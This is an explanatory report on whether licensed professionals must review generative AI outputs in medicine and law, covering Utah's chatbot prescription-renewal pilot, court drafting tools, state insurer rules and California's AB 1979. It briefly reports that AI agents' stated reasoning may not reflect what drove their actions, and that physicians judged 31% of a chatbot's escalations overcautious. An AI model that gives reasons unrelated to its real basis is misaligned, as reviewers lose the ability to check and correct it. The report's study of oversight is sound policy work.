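# Human review of generative AI in medicine and law, and proposals to ban unreviewed decisions

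## What it means for a human to review an AI decision

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content, whereas many older systems in hospitals and courts produce only a score or a label. Doctors use it to write visit notes and suggest diagnoses, and lawyers and judges use it for research memos and draft documents. Human review means that a person assesses the model's output and can change the result. An unreviewed decision is an AI output that changes someone's treatment, rights or money before any qualified person has assessed that case. Legislatures, courts and professional bodies disagree about whether a licensed professional must review the output before it affects anyone, and some want to ban unreviewed decisions.

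Much of this software is only decision support, meaning that it informs a professional's decision without making it. The distinction blurs when a busy professional signs nearly every draft the software produces, because each draft is then close to being a decision already.

### Two cases from start to finish

In most decisions of this kind, someone gathers the facts, drafts an answer, decides, and acts on the decision. A model can take over any of these four stages.

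In January 2026, Utah began letting Doctronic, a New York startup, use a chatbot to handle prescription renewals for patients such as someone with high blood pressure who has no refills left. The state allows this under a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited agreement in which a regulator suspends certain rules so that a company can test a product under conditions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, 190 drugs are eligible, and pain medicines, ADHD medicines and injectables are excluded.

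The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps for renewing a prescription by chatbot. The patient verifies her identity through an outside service and photographs the old label or the bottle. The software reads the drug and dose from the photo, matches the name, and checks Surescripts, a prescription records service, for anything newer. If it finds a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a provider with a Utah licence. Otherwise the chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, whether she has noticed side effects, and what else she takes. The software then drafts a renewal of the same drug for another 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Either a person or the software decides whether to issue the renewal, which then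 goes to the pharmacy if approved.

In a hypothetical small claims case, a tenant sues her former landlord for a $1,500 deposit, and neither has a lawyer. The evidence is a claim form, a lease, some photographs of a carpet and whatever the two say at the hearing. A model summarizes the papers and drafts an order requiring the landlord to return $900, with a paragraph of reasons. The judge signs it, the clerk enters the judgment, and the tenant can collect. Tools for this kind of work exist, and the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing one, called Learned Hand, in February 2026. According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), about six civil judges have the tool, which condenses motions and drafts tentative rulings that a judge can still change. A report published by LAist says documents from the test point to possible later use in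 criminal cases.

### Where a person can stand

In the strictest arrangement, known as human in the loop, nothing the AI drafts takes effect until a person approves it. A physician would read the patient's answers before the renewal went out, and the judge would read the file before signing. Researchers often use the phrase more loosely. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also count people who give a system feedback or label its data.

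Another arrangement takes less staff time because people handle only the exceptions. The software finishes routine cases and flags the rest, such as a patient whose records show a changed dose, or a deposit claim with a counterclaim. The weakness is that the software does the sorting, so no person sees a difficult case that it misclassifies as routine.

A reviewer can also check only a sample of decisions. A physician who reads one renewal in ten can estimate how often the system makes mistakes and have it corrected. This protects later patients, but not a patient whose bad renewal was among the nine the physician didn't read. The last form of review is the appeal, in which a person looks at a decision only if somebody complains. Appeals work better for the landlord than for the patient, because he knows that he lost, while she may blame her dizziness on age and not complain.

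When the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in, the arrangement is usually called human on the loop. Sampling and exception handling are versions of it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output before it does harm, and systemic oversight, in which developers watch performance over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. Only real-time oversight can stop a particular bad renewal, but the paper recommends both, along with a layer of compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts.

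Utah's plan reduces human review in stages. According to HLTH (2026), clinicians review the first 250 refills and then a 10% sample, after which there are random audits. Becker's Hospital Review puts the threshold at 250 refills in each class of medication, which would require much more review. In April, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) wrote to the state's medical board that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. Early news coverage described the program as renewing prescriptions without any doctor, which was its eventual aim.

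### When a signature is not a review

A person can approve a decision without meaningfully reviewing it. Meaningful review requires someone with the competence, information, time and authority to reach a different result, and a signature is evidence of authority at most. Suppose the small-claims judge has forty draft orders to review in an afternoon. She is competent and free to change them, but she reads only the drafts, and one omits a photograph showing that the carpet was already stained when the tenant moved in. She signs that order without the information she needed to review it meaningfully.

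Besides overwork, another cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it missed, because the machine produced it. Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one prompt after another stop attending to what they approve. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organization makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

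In the Utah agreement, the state promises not to discipline a provider who takes part solely as the "named prescriber" and never deals with the patient or with another provider. This matters little while a physician approves every renewal. Once physicians review only a sample, most prescriptions could carry the name of a doctor who has not looked at the case, and a pharmacist could not tell from the name alone.

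Even in the first phase, when physicians review every renewal, they judge it on what the chatbot has collected. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that doctors were in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". If a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem, the doctor will not learn of it from her answers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses whether the state should require access to the patient's existing health record. Doctronic fairly points out in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions with no clinical contact at all, so a careful consultation may be the wrong thing to compare the chatbot with.

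### Why medicine and law

One reason for treating medicine and law differently from uses such as writing product descriptions is that the harm can be severe and hard to undo. Several common blood-pressure drugs can injure a fetus, so if a patient has become pregnant since her last appointment, someone needs to notice before her prescription is renewed. A court can reverse a money judgment, but it cannot easily give back a home lost to eviction or months spent in jail.

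The people affected also have little ability to protect themselves. A patient cannot usually tell a safe prescription renewal from an unsafe one, and a landlord without a lawyer may not know that a case cited against him does not exist. Society has dealt with this gap mostly by licensing doctors and lawyers, who owe duties to the people they serve and can lose their living for neglecting them. AI models hold no licence, so they cannot be penalised this way. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives an example of a clinician's duty in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. If a patient who comes in for a renewal mentions a headache or a rash, the clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

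In law, the losing party is also entitled to know why he lost, partly so that he can decide whether to appeal, and the reasons he is given ought to be the ones that actually produced the result. A model can write persuasive reasons for almost any outcome. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which the reasoning that AI agents gave did not reflect what had driven their actions. A judge who adopts a model's reasons without working through the case gives the losing party reasons in form only. EU law addresses similar concerns by requiring human oversight for a wider category of "high-risk" uses.

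### What changes when the output is text

Medicine and law used automated tools long before chatbots. A typical one estimates a probability from a fixed set of inputs, for example the risk of stroke from age, blood pressure and smoking. Such a tool can be badly wrong, and Mitchell and colleagues note that the more accurate ones became harder to explain. But the reviewer has only one number to question, and researchers can compare thousands of those numbers with what later happened to the patients.

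Generated text is harder to check because a long answer often has no single correct version to compare it with. It may also contain hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or invented. Good prose is not a reliable sign that a language model's answer is correct, though people usually treat it as a sign that a writer knows the subject. Mitchell and colleagues describe studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as evidence that an answer was accurate.

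Anyone with the data can test whether a risk score is well calibrated, meaning that about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk go on to have the event. When a chatbot writes that it is certain, that statement is itself generated text, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often the model is right. A chatbot's decision may also depend on how a patient phrases a symptom. If one patient writes that she feels "a bit dizzy getting up" and another, with the same symptom, writes that she "nearly fainted", the model may renew the drug for the first and refer the second to a doctor. A scoring tool with a box for dizziness would treat them alike, though it would also lose whatever the difference in phrasing conveyed.

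A flaw in a model can recur in every clinic or court that uses it, whereas a careless doctor makes mistakes in one practice. Scoring tools have this problem too, but a single general-purpose model can underlie many products and many kinds of task. Case-by-case review handles such flaws poorly because each reviewer sees one plausible draft, and the pattern shows up only when someone compares many of them. This is a reason to examine a sample of drafts together even where a person approves each one.

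### Error rates and current use

Utah has published data on how often physicians agree with an AI system's decisions about prescription renewals. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026), Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information first, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. The software would therefore have gone ahead where a doctor would have paused in six or seven of every 100 requests. The physicians also thought 31% of the escalations were overcautious.

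These disagreement rates are only a rough guide to error. A doctor may want a lab result even when the renewal was right, or may agree with the software because both missed the same problem. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians; the state has begun an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* includes an earlier update, from about three months in, on how severe the disagreements were. Doctronic's analyses had put the reported cases between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", and the office had received no report of a serious safety incident.

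The evidence for law here is an anecdote from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey that asked federal judges about AI use but did not measure accuracy. One judge wrote that a law clerk, after finishing a memo, had an AI tool write one on the same question out of curiosity. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI memo were fake. The judge did not know which tool it was, and one memo cannot establish an error rate for legal AI, though invented citations have also appeared in real court filings. Jaitley and colleagues add that tools connected to a legal database can reduce the risk of fake cases, but that other mistakes, such as misstating what a real case held, are harder to eliminate.

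The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of physicians picked at least one of 17 listed uses of AI. The association's press release (American Medical Association, 2026) reports that 81% use AI in their practices, but that figure is for "any awareness or use" and includes a further 9% who did not know which AI uses their practice offered. The better figure for use is therefore 72%, which is slightly less than double the 38% in 2023, although the press release announced a doubling. Most of this use is far from autonomous medicine. Physicians use AI to summarize research and standards of care (39%), document visits and billing codes (28%), and help with diagnosis (17%).

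Judges are more cautious. Jaitley and colleagues wrote to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Just over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30%. Two of 110 judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, and two ticked "make decisions". Because only 22% responded, the judges who answered may differ from those who did not. The figures may also miss AI use by clerks, since several judges did not know whether their clerks used it. A judge could therefore review a draft with some care without knowing that a model had written it.

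There are three competing positions on what the rules should be. The first is that decisions of this kind belong to licensed professionals, who must authorize each one before it takes effect. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) took this position when it asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The second, held by Doctronic and the officials who approved its pilot, is that AI may act alone on a defined task once testing has shown that it performs the task safely. The third is that a human sign-off is a weak safeguard in itself, and lawmakers should not rely on it unless the reviewer can actually catch and correct mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues supply much of the argument for this third position.

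## Keeping medical decisions with licensed clinicians

A person needs a state licence to diagnose, prescribe or treat in the United States, and most American rules on AI in medicine build on that requirement. In California, only a licensed natural person may practise medicine, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), so software may not diagnose or treat a patient. A doctor may use AI as long as her care meets the standard of a reasonably careful doctor. Supporters of stricter rules think this is too loose, because a doctor can keep her licence and title while software makes most of the decisions.

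### The case for professional judgment

The California Nurses Association, a union, holds the strictest version of this position. It sponsored AB 1979, a 2026 California bill on AI in hospitals and clinics. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026), a staff analysis for legislators, includes the union's arguments. The union wants a "human in command", meaning that the clinician makes the decision herself. A clinic could not use an AI tool in place of a clinician for a task that legally requires a licensed one. The union rejects what it calls the "false promise" of a human in the loop, where AI does the substantive clinical work and the clinician signs off.

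One reason for this view is that medical data leave out things clinicians know. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026) describes a well-known example in which a hospital trained several models on the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients to predict which new patients were in most danger. One of the most accurate models recommended treating people with asthma as outpatients, because asthmatics in the records had died less often than other patients. They had died less often because hospitals automatically gave them more intensive care, since asthma makes pneumonia so dangerous. Most doctors would have seen the mistake at once. However, this was a predictive model rather than a generative one. The hospital also found the problem in testing, so people who want to let AI act alone after testing can also cite the example.

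Clinicians who support limits on chatbot therapy complain that the software misses a client's tone and eye contact and has little information about their background, according to EIN Presswire's *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*.

Another reason to keep decisions with clinicians is that statistics describe groups, while a clinician treats one person. In 2007 developers produced a calculator to help doctors judge whether a woman could safely give birth vaginally after a caesarean. A study ten years later found that it predicted a lower chance of success for Black and Latino patients than for similar white women, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that doctors performed more caesareans on them as a result. Doctors made the final decisions, but the bias still affected care. That supports the union's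 low opinion of signing off, but it also casts doubt on professional judgment, which these doctors were free to use. The bill's author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, made a similar concession when she said a human in the loop was "not a panacea". She cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when a systematically biased model assisted them.

The union also argues that software is less accountable than a clinician because no licensing board can discipline it. A patient can sue the company that made the software, but nobody there risks losing a license to practice over one careless renewal.

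The last argument is about trust. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that supported the bill, told the Assembly Committee on Health that patients often do not know AI is involved in their care, and that letting untested systems guide that care would undermine public trust. Le Ondra Clark Harvey, who heads an association of California behavioral health providers, told lawmakers that "the difference between a licensed clinician and an automated response is not technical", according to the Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026). Trust seems to be the weakest of these arguments for a ban, because it supports telling patients about the AI at least as well as it supports a ban. California already requires a disclaimer on AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information, except for written messages that a licensed provider reviews before they are sent.

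Doctors' organizations use the same vocabulary but reach a different conclusion. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which implies that the software assists a doctor who remains in charge. It has concentrated on insurers, and its *State Legislative Activity* (2025) reports that it told a national group of insurance legislators that it supported guardrails on health plans' use of AI in deciding claims. The California Medical Association opposed the early drafts of AB 1979 as a "blanket ban" on clinicians' use of AI in their decisions. For these doctors, professional judgment includes the freedom to choose their own tools, while for nurses it means protection from the hospital's choice, because they usually work with whatever software the hospital buys.

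The argument from missing facts is also limited, because it works only if the clinician learns something that the software did not. California does not require a doctor to see a patient in person, or even talk with her in real time, before diagnosing her or choosing a treatment, provided remote care meets the usual standard. A doctor who prescribes from an online questionnaire has roughly the same facts as a chatbot that asked the same questions. The doctor may still reason better about them, but researchers can measure this, and it may change as the models improve.

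### The charge that these rules protect jobs

Critics say rules of this kind protect the profession's market, and there is some basis for the suspicion. According to the Los Angeles Times, supporters of SB 903, a California bill on AI in psychotherapy, argued that it would protect consumers and also protect licensed professionals from displacement. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that the week after AB 1979 passed, members of the union behind it were picketing Kaiser hospitals over AI.

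Such a rule burdens people who cannot find a clinician. According to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Sen. Steve Padilla's office, nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Padilla wrote SB 903, and his office used the shortage to explain why people turn to chatbots and need protection from them. Robert Boykin of TechNet, a technology trade group, cited the same shortage to argue against the bill. He told the Los Angeles Times that it would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools that help patients reach care faster.

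The nurses reply that their jobs and their patients are in danger for the same reason. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, the union's president, said employers were bringing AI into work that nurses and doctors ought to do, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language report that draws on the Mercury News. In July the National Union of Healthcare Workers complained to state and federal authorities that Kaiser used an algorithm to recommend levels of mental health care without oversight by a licensed clinician. Kaiser did not answer questions about the complaint, but said that its clinicians, not AI, make the care decisions.

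AB 1979 applies to work that already requires a licence and reserves no new tasks for anyone, so the complaint about protected markets is really a complaint about licensing. Economists have long made that complaint, and defenders have answered that licensing also keeps incompetent people out.

The doctors' behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the charge of protectionism. The California Medical Association and the California Radiological Society both opposed the early drafts, though a ban on AI in clinical work would presumably have protected their members from competition. The charge fits the nurses' union better, since hospitals employ most of its members and could decide to employ fewer. Even so, a rule can protect both jobs and patients, and its sponsor's motive does not settle whether it makes patients safer. The charge does have some force, because no version of AB 1979 made an exception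 for software that careful testing had shown to be as safe as a clinician.

### What insurers may not do with AI

Most state laws on AI in health care that require a human decision apply to insurers. Before paying for a scan or an operation, an insurer often requires prior authorization, in which the doctor asks for approval and the insurer judges whether the care is medically necessary. A decision to deny, reduce or delay coverage based on medical necessity is called an adverse determination. The table draws on summaries from the American Medical Association, the Assembly Committee on Health, and *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026).

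| Law | Decisions it covers | Rule | Does it bar approval by AI alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska LB 77 (2025) | Denying, delaying or modifying care | AI may not be the sole basis | No |
| Washington SB 5395 (2026) | Denying, delaying or limiting care | No relying solely on AI; a licensed or qualified professional makes any adverse determination | No |
| Indiana HB 1271 (2026) | Downcoding, or paying a claim at a cheaper billing code | AI may not be the sole basis unless a professional reviews the medical record | No |
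| Texas SB 815 (2025) | Adverse determinations | An automated system may not make one "wholly or partly" | No |
| Arizona HB 2175 (2025) | Denials on medical necessity | The medical director reviews each one and uses independent judgment | No |
| Georgia SB 544 (2026) | Adverse determinations | A licensed provider must review and approve | No |
| Utah SB 319 (2026) | Adverse determinations | The professional's judgment must be separate from the AI's recommendation | No |
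| California SB 1120 (2024) | Insurers' reviews of care in general | AI may not supplant a provider's decision and must use the patient's own history | Unclear |
| Alabama SB 63 (2026) | Prior authorization | Decisions must rest on the patient's history as her own doctor presents it | No |

Small differences in wording can matter a good deal. Suppose a doctor requests an MRI of a patient's knee, and the insurer's software recommends refusing because the patient has not tried physiotherapy. In Nebraska the insurer may refuse if the recommendation is not its only basis. An employee who reads the recommendation and agrees has arguably added a second basis, even if he spends only a few seconds on it and never opens the patient's file. Indiana's rule on downcoding is firmer because it requires the professional to look at the medical record.

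The Texas law appears much stricter. If software may not make even part of an adverse determination, an insurer takes a risk whenever it shows the reviewer a recommendation to refuse. But the law also allows automated systems for administrative support, and an insurer could argue that the software only prepared the file and the reviewer made the whole decision. The outcome depends on whether a recommendation counts as part of the determination or as a step before it.

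Arizona's legislature avoided this problem by removing references to AI from its bill. Earlier versions addressed the use of AI in claims decisions, but the enacted law requires the medical director to review each denial individually, without relying solely on recommendations "from any other source". The director therefore can't sign off on denials in a batch. The rule applies whether a recommendation comes from software, a junior nurse or an outside contractor, so nobody has to argue about whether a program counts as AI.

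Utah requires a professional's judgment to be separate from the AI's recommendation and not dictated by it. This rule comes closest to what patients presumably want, but a regulator would struggle to enforce it. After seeing the recommendation, even the reviewer may not know whether they would have reached the same answer without it. Georgia's rule is easier to check because an insurer can log who reviewed and approved a refusal, though the log cannot show how carefully that person read the file.

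Some states also collect figures on denials, which regulators can use without knowing what a reviewer was thinking. Washington requires insurers to report how many requests they denied with the aid of AI. Maryland requires quarterly reports on adverse decisions, including whether the insurer used AI or other software, and the state's insurance commissioner may investigate a significant rise. If an insurer's refusals double after it installs a new system, the increase will appear in the figures even if a doctor signed every refusal.

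### Why automated approvals are lawful

Nearly all of these laws cover only decisions that go against the patient. Except possibly in California, where the wording is less definite, an insurer can let software approve an MRI scan without anyone reviewing the request, although Alabama would still require the software to use the patient's own history. Georgia's law expressly permits AI to take part in prior authorization decisions.

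This makes sense for insurance. A wrongful refusal can leave a patient without care she needs, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money. It can also expose her to a useless operation, but her own doctor, who recommended it, will usually be a check against that. Automatic approval gets people their treatment sooner and leaves reviewers more time for harder requests. But if software approves every request that meets its criteria, the reviewer knows that it did not approve any of the cases he sees, so the sorting works as a recommendation to refuse.

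The reasoning does not carry over to treatment. When a chatbot handles a request to renew a blood-pressure drug, approval can injure the patient, while a refusal usually sends her to a doctor. A law modelled on the insurance statutes would therefore require review of refusals, which are safer, but not of approvals. States that want to keep clinicians in charge of care have had to write different rules.

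### Rules for treatment

Illinois passed one of the broadest such laws in 2025, HB 1806, which restricts AI in therapy. According to the American Medical Association's summary, only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, talk with clients therapeutically, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may write a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it.

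The Illinois law combines a review rule with outright bans. A therapist may use AI to prepare her notes and may use an AI-drafted treatment plan once she has reviewed it, but she may not let AI counsel a client between sessions, even if she reads the full transcript afterwards. The law does not apply to physicians, so a psychiatrist and a counsellor can be under different rules for the same software. This difference is hard to justify by the risk to patients, who may see either one for the same illness.

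Other states set different limits. Maine bars mental health professionals from using AI for treatment decisions or therapeutic communication but allows it for administrative work. Nevada prohibits companies from offering AI mental health chatbots, while Utah permits them if they disclose that they are AI, according to the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*. Outside mental health, Texas allows practitioners to use AI in recommending a diagnosis or treatment if they tell patients and review all the records it creates. Delaware's rule is narrower. It bars any nonhuman entity from holding a licence as a nurse, physician or physician assistant, but does little to stop a doctor from signing AI drafts without reviewing them.

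### How California's AB 1979 changed

AB 1979 went through several very different versions between March and September 2026, which are easiest to compare using an example. Suppose a California clinic uses software that interviews patients and drafts 50 prescription renewals. A physician reads a list with a one-line summary of each renewal, then approves all 50 with one click without opening any patient's records.

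The version of 19 March prohibited hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI "for any activity requiring the use of professional judgment" by a licensed professional. Its examples included assessing a patient's condition, teaching patients about their health problems, and handing over responsibility for a patient to a colleague. Deciding whether a drug still suits a patient takes professional judgment, so the clinic would have broken the rule by using AI to draft renewals, even if the physician had spent ten minutes on each patient. The California Medical Association objected that the bill would prohibit tools "even when these tools are used under the direct supervision of a physician", including systems that warn of a patient's deterioration. That seems right for this draft, though the bill exempted documentation that needed no professional judgment.

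The Assembly Committee on Health suggested a narrower verb, and the version of 9 April banned AI only where it would "replace the use of professional judgment". The clinic could now use its software if the physician decided each case herself. Approving 50 renewals from a list looks like replacement, since she used little judgment of her own. But the version did not define "replace", and a physician who opened ten of the 50 records would not have known whether the software had replaced her judgment. A coalition of hospitals, health plans and physicians' groups called the phrase vague and said it would lead to "an effective ban".

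Later in April the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the rule around decision support. Under the version of 23 April, a clinic had to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of a clinical decision support system. That requirement alone would have applied Nebraska's insurance rule to treatment, and a physician might have satisfied it by glancing at a patient's age. But the clinic also had to ensure that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on the system's output. A physician who read each record and made up her own mind would have met this second requirement, but one who approved decisions for 50 patients with a single click almost certainly would not have.

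This draft was probably the best for a patient worried about doctors signing off without reviewing, because it allowed AI assistance and made the clinic responsible for actual review. It would also have been the hardest to comply with, because a clinic can give a doctor time and records but cannot easily ensure that she thinks independently. According to the Medical Board of California, each failure could have cost the clinic up to $2,500 as unfair competition.

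By 2 July the legislature had replaced that requirement with the one that became law. A second Medical Board of California *Legislative Analysis* (2026) lists the changes, and GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the final statute. A clinic must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when a decision support system informs a patient's care. It also may not use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that legally requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Sheppard, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy*, 2026).

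The clinic in the example probably complies with the enacted rule. The physician could have opened any record, changed any dose or refused any renewal, so she retained the ability to use her judgment even though she did not use it. The software did not act independently, because nothing went to a pharmacy until she clicked. If the clinic gave her five minutes for the whole list or penalized her for slowing down, a lawyer could argue that she was unable to use her judgment in practice and that reasonable steps include giving her enough time. The statute does not define reasonable steps, so a court or a licensing board may have to decide.

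The law does stop California clinics from letting software issue most prescription renewals by itself, the arrangement Utah's pilot is working towards, however good the software's record. It is strict about AI that acts without a clinician but lenient about clinicians who add almost nothing. KALW described the bill as requiring a doctor or nurse to have "the final say", which is accurate only if signing off on the software's decision is enough.

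California law also requires an appropriate prior examination and a medical reason before a physician prescribes, and she must meet the standard of care whatever software she uses. If one of the 50 patients had become pregnant and a careful doctor would have noticed, the Medical Board could discipline the physician even though the clinic had complied with AB 1979.

The law applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices, so the ban does not cover a technology company that offers a chatbot directly to patients unless it also runs one of these. Another part of the bill requires such a company to treat users' health information as confidential, and the general prohibition on practising medicine without a licence still applies to it.

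Enforcement also became weaker. The early drafts treated a breach as unfair competition and relied on the penalties in hospital and clinic licensing laws, which include fines of up to $1,000 and up to 180 days in jail for wilful or repeated violations. The final text has neither provision. Medical boards can discipline physicians, and licensing boards can seek a court order where a violation amounts to unlicensed practice. The statute sets no penalty of its own for a hospital that leaves its nurses no time to question an AI's advice, though it preserves remedies under other laws.

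These changes led most of the important opponents to drop their opposition. World Journal reports that the California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association were neutral on the final law. A hospital association spokesman said it preserved doctors' and nurses' right to use AI tools that help patients. Spokespeople for Bonta and for the nurses' union gave no examples when asked which current uses the law would prohibit. The union had nonetheless celebrated AB 1979 and a companion bill as "the nation's strongest protections" of their kind, in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*. That may be true of AI acting alone, but the April draft would have done more to address the union's original complaint about clinicians who merely sign off.

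### The two vetoes

The companion bill, AB 2575, would have required hospitals and clinics to give staff information about AI tools, including notice that they could override an output when their judgment called for it, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575* (2026). A later version would have barred employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding a decision support tool or for relying on one, as the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) explains. The worker would still have had to meet the standard of care. The bill also addressed who is liable when a clinician fails to override the AI.

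Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. The two bills complemented each other, because a nurse has little real ability to exercise independent judgment if her employer can discipline her for using it. Without AB 2575, she would have to argue that protecting her from such discipline is one of the reasonable steps AB 1979 requires.

He also vetoed SB 903, the psychotherapy bill, which had passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The bill would have prohibited companies from offering therapy through companion chatbots. Therapists could have used AI only for limited administrative or supplementary support, and AI could not have written treatment plans without professional review, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk*. Opponents complained that clinicians would constantly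 have to sign off on even routine AI activity.

The National Law Review reports that Newsom concluded SB 903 was overly broad but invited a narrower version. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) adds that in both veto messages he praised the bills' aims and urged the legislature to return to them. AB 1979 preserves part of SB 903 by barring clinics from letting AI perform a licensed therapist's work independently. That rule does not cover companies that sell therapy chatbots to the public without running a clinic, and these companies were the main target of Padilla's bill.

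### The federal test for decision support

Federal law approaches the same problem through the software itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that diagnoses or treats disease can be one. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from the definition of a device, so that developers could sell it without FDA review. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

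- It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables that professional to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

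The last condition matters most in disputes about AI. For example, two programs might both recommend renewing a patient's blood-pressure drug. The first displays her recent readings, her kidney test and the guideline it applied, so a physician can check the recommendation against each of them. The second displays only the word "renew". Only the first could qualify for the exclusion, even if the second were right more often.

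Like AB 1979, the test concerns what a clinician is able to do, so a program can qualify if its reasons are open to inspection, even if a busy physician never inspects them. With generative AI, even a physician who checks the readings and the guideline cannot be sure she has reviewed the real basis for the recommendation, because the model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced it.

In January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on how it applies the test. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options fell outside the exclusion. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers had complained that they had to invent alternatives no doctor would choose. But a single answer is easier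 to accept without thinking than a list the doctor has to choose from.

The exclusion covers only software that advises professionals. It does not cover a chatbot that renews prescriptions without a clinician, because no one is there to review the basis of the recommendation. The chatbot's developer would need other grounds to avoid FDA oversight.

### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Federal law can pre-empt (override) state law, and some officials and companies want it to do so for AI. In Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, President Trump called for "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he requested a legislative proposal to override conflicting ones. Overriding a state statute requires an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation issued under one, or a court ruling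 that the statute conflicts with federal law, so a president cannot do it by executive order.

Congress had passed no significant legislation on AI in health care by May 2026, according to Silverboard and colleagues. On 30 September, the day he signed AB 1979, Newsom criticized Trump for the lack of comprehensive federal AI regulation, CBS News reports in *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. The day before, Trump had announced that leading technology companies had signed an accord to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, so it does not pre-empt the state health laws, which remain in force unless a court strikes them down.

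Some older federal statutes do limit what states can regulate. Since 1976, federal law has barred states from setting safety requirements for a medical device that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. The Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents device makers, warned in the spring that AB 1979 could conflict with federal requirements for devices such as imaging tools that flag possible abnormalities. The argument is weaker against the final version, which governs how a clinic uses AI and sets no standard for how a company designs it. A manufacturer might still argue that a state in effect regulates a device when it forbids the use the FDA cleared it for.

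The gap is larger for insurance. ERISA, a 1974 law on employee benefits, prevents states from applying insurance law to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, as many large employers do. Nebraska's ban on AI as the sole basis for a denial would therefore protect a patient whose employer bought an insurance policy, but probably not one whose employer pays claims itself, even if the same company handles both patients' claims. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that serve many older Americans, are mainly subject to federal rules, which allow AI to assist with prior authorization if it takes account of the patient's own condition and her doctor's recommendations.

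## Keeping legal judgment with judges, arbitrators and lawyers

Judges and lawyers sometimes argue that a ruling deserves obedience only if it comes from someone with the authority to give it. On this view, even a model that never made a mistake could not legitimately decide a tenant's claim for her deposit. By contrast, the case for keeping clinicians in charge mostly concerns what happens to patients, so it would be much weaker if software treated them better than doctors do.

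People often confuse this argument from legitimacy with the simpler complaint that AI invents cases and misreads evidence, but the two justify different rules. Legislators could relax a rule requiring checks for errors if models improved, while a rule about who has the authority to judge would stay the same however accurate the models became.

### The argument from legitimacy

The argument runs roughly as follows:

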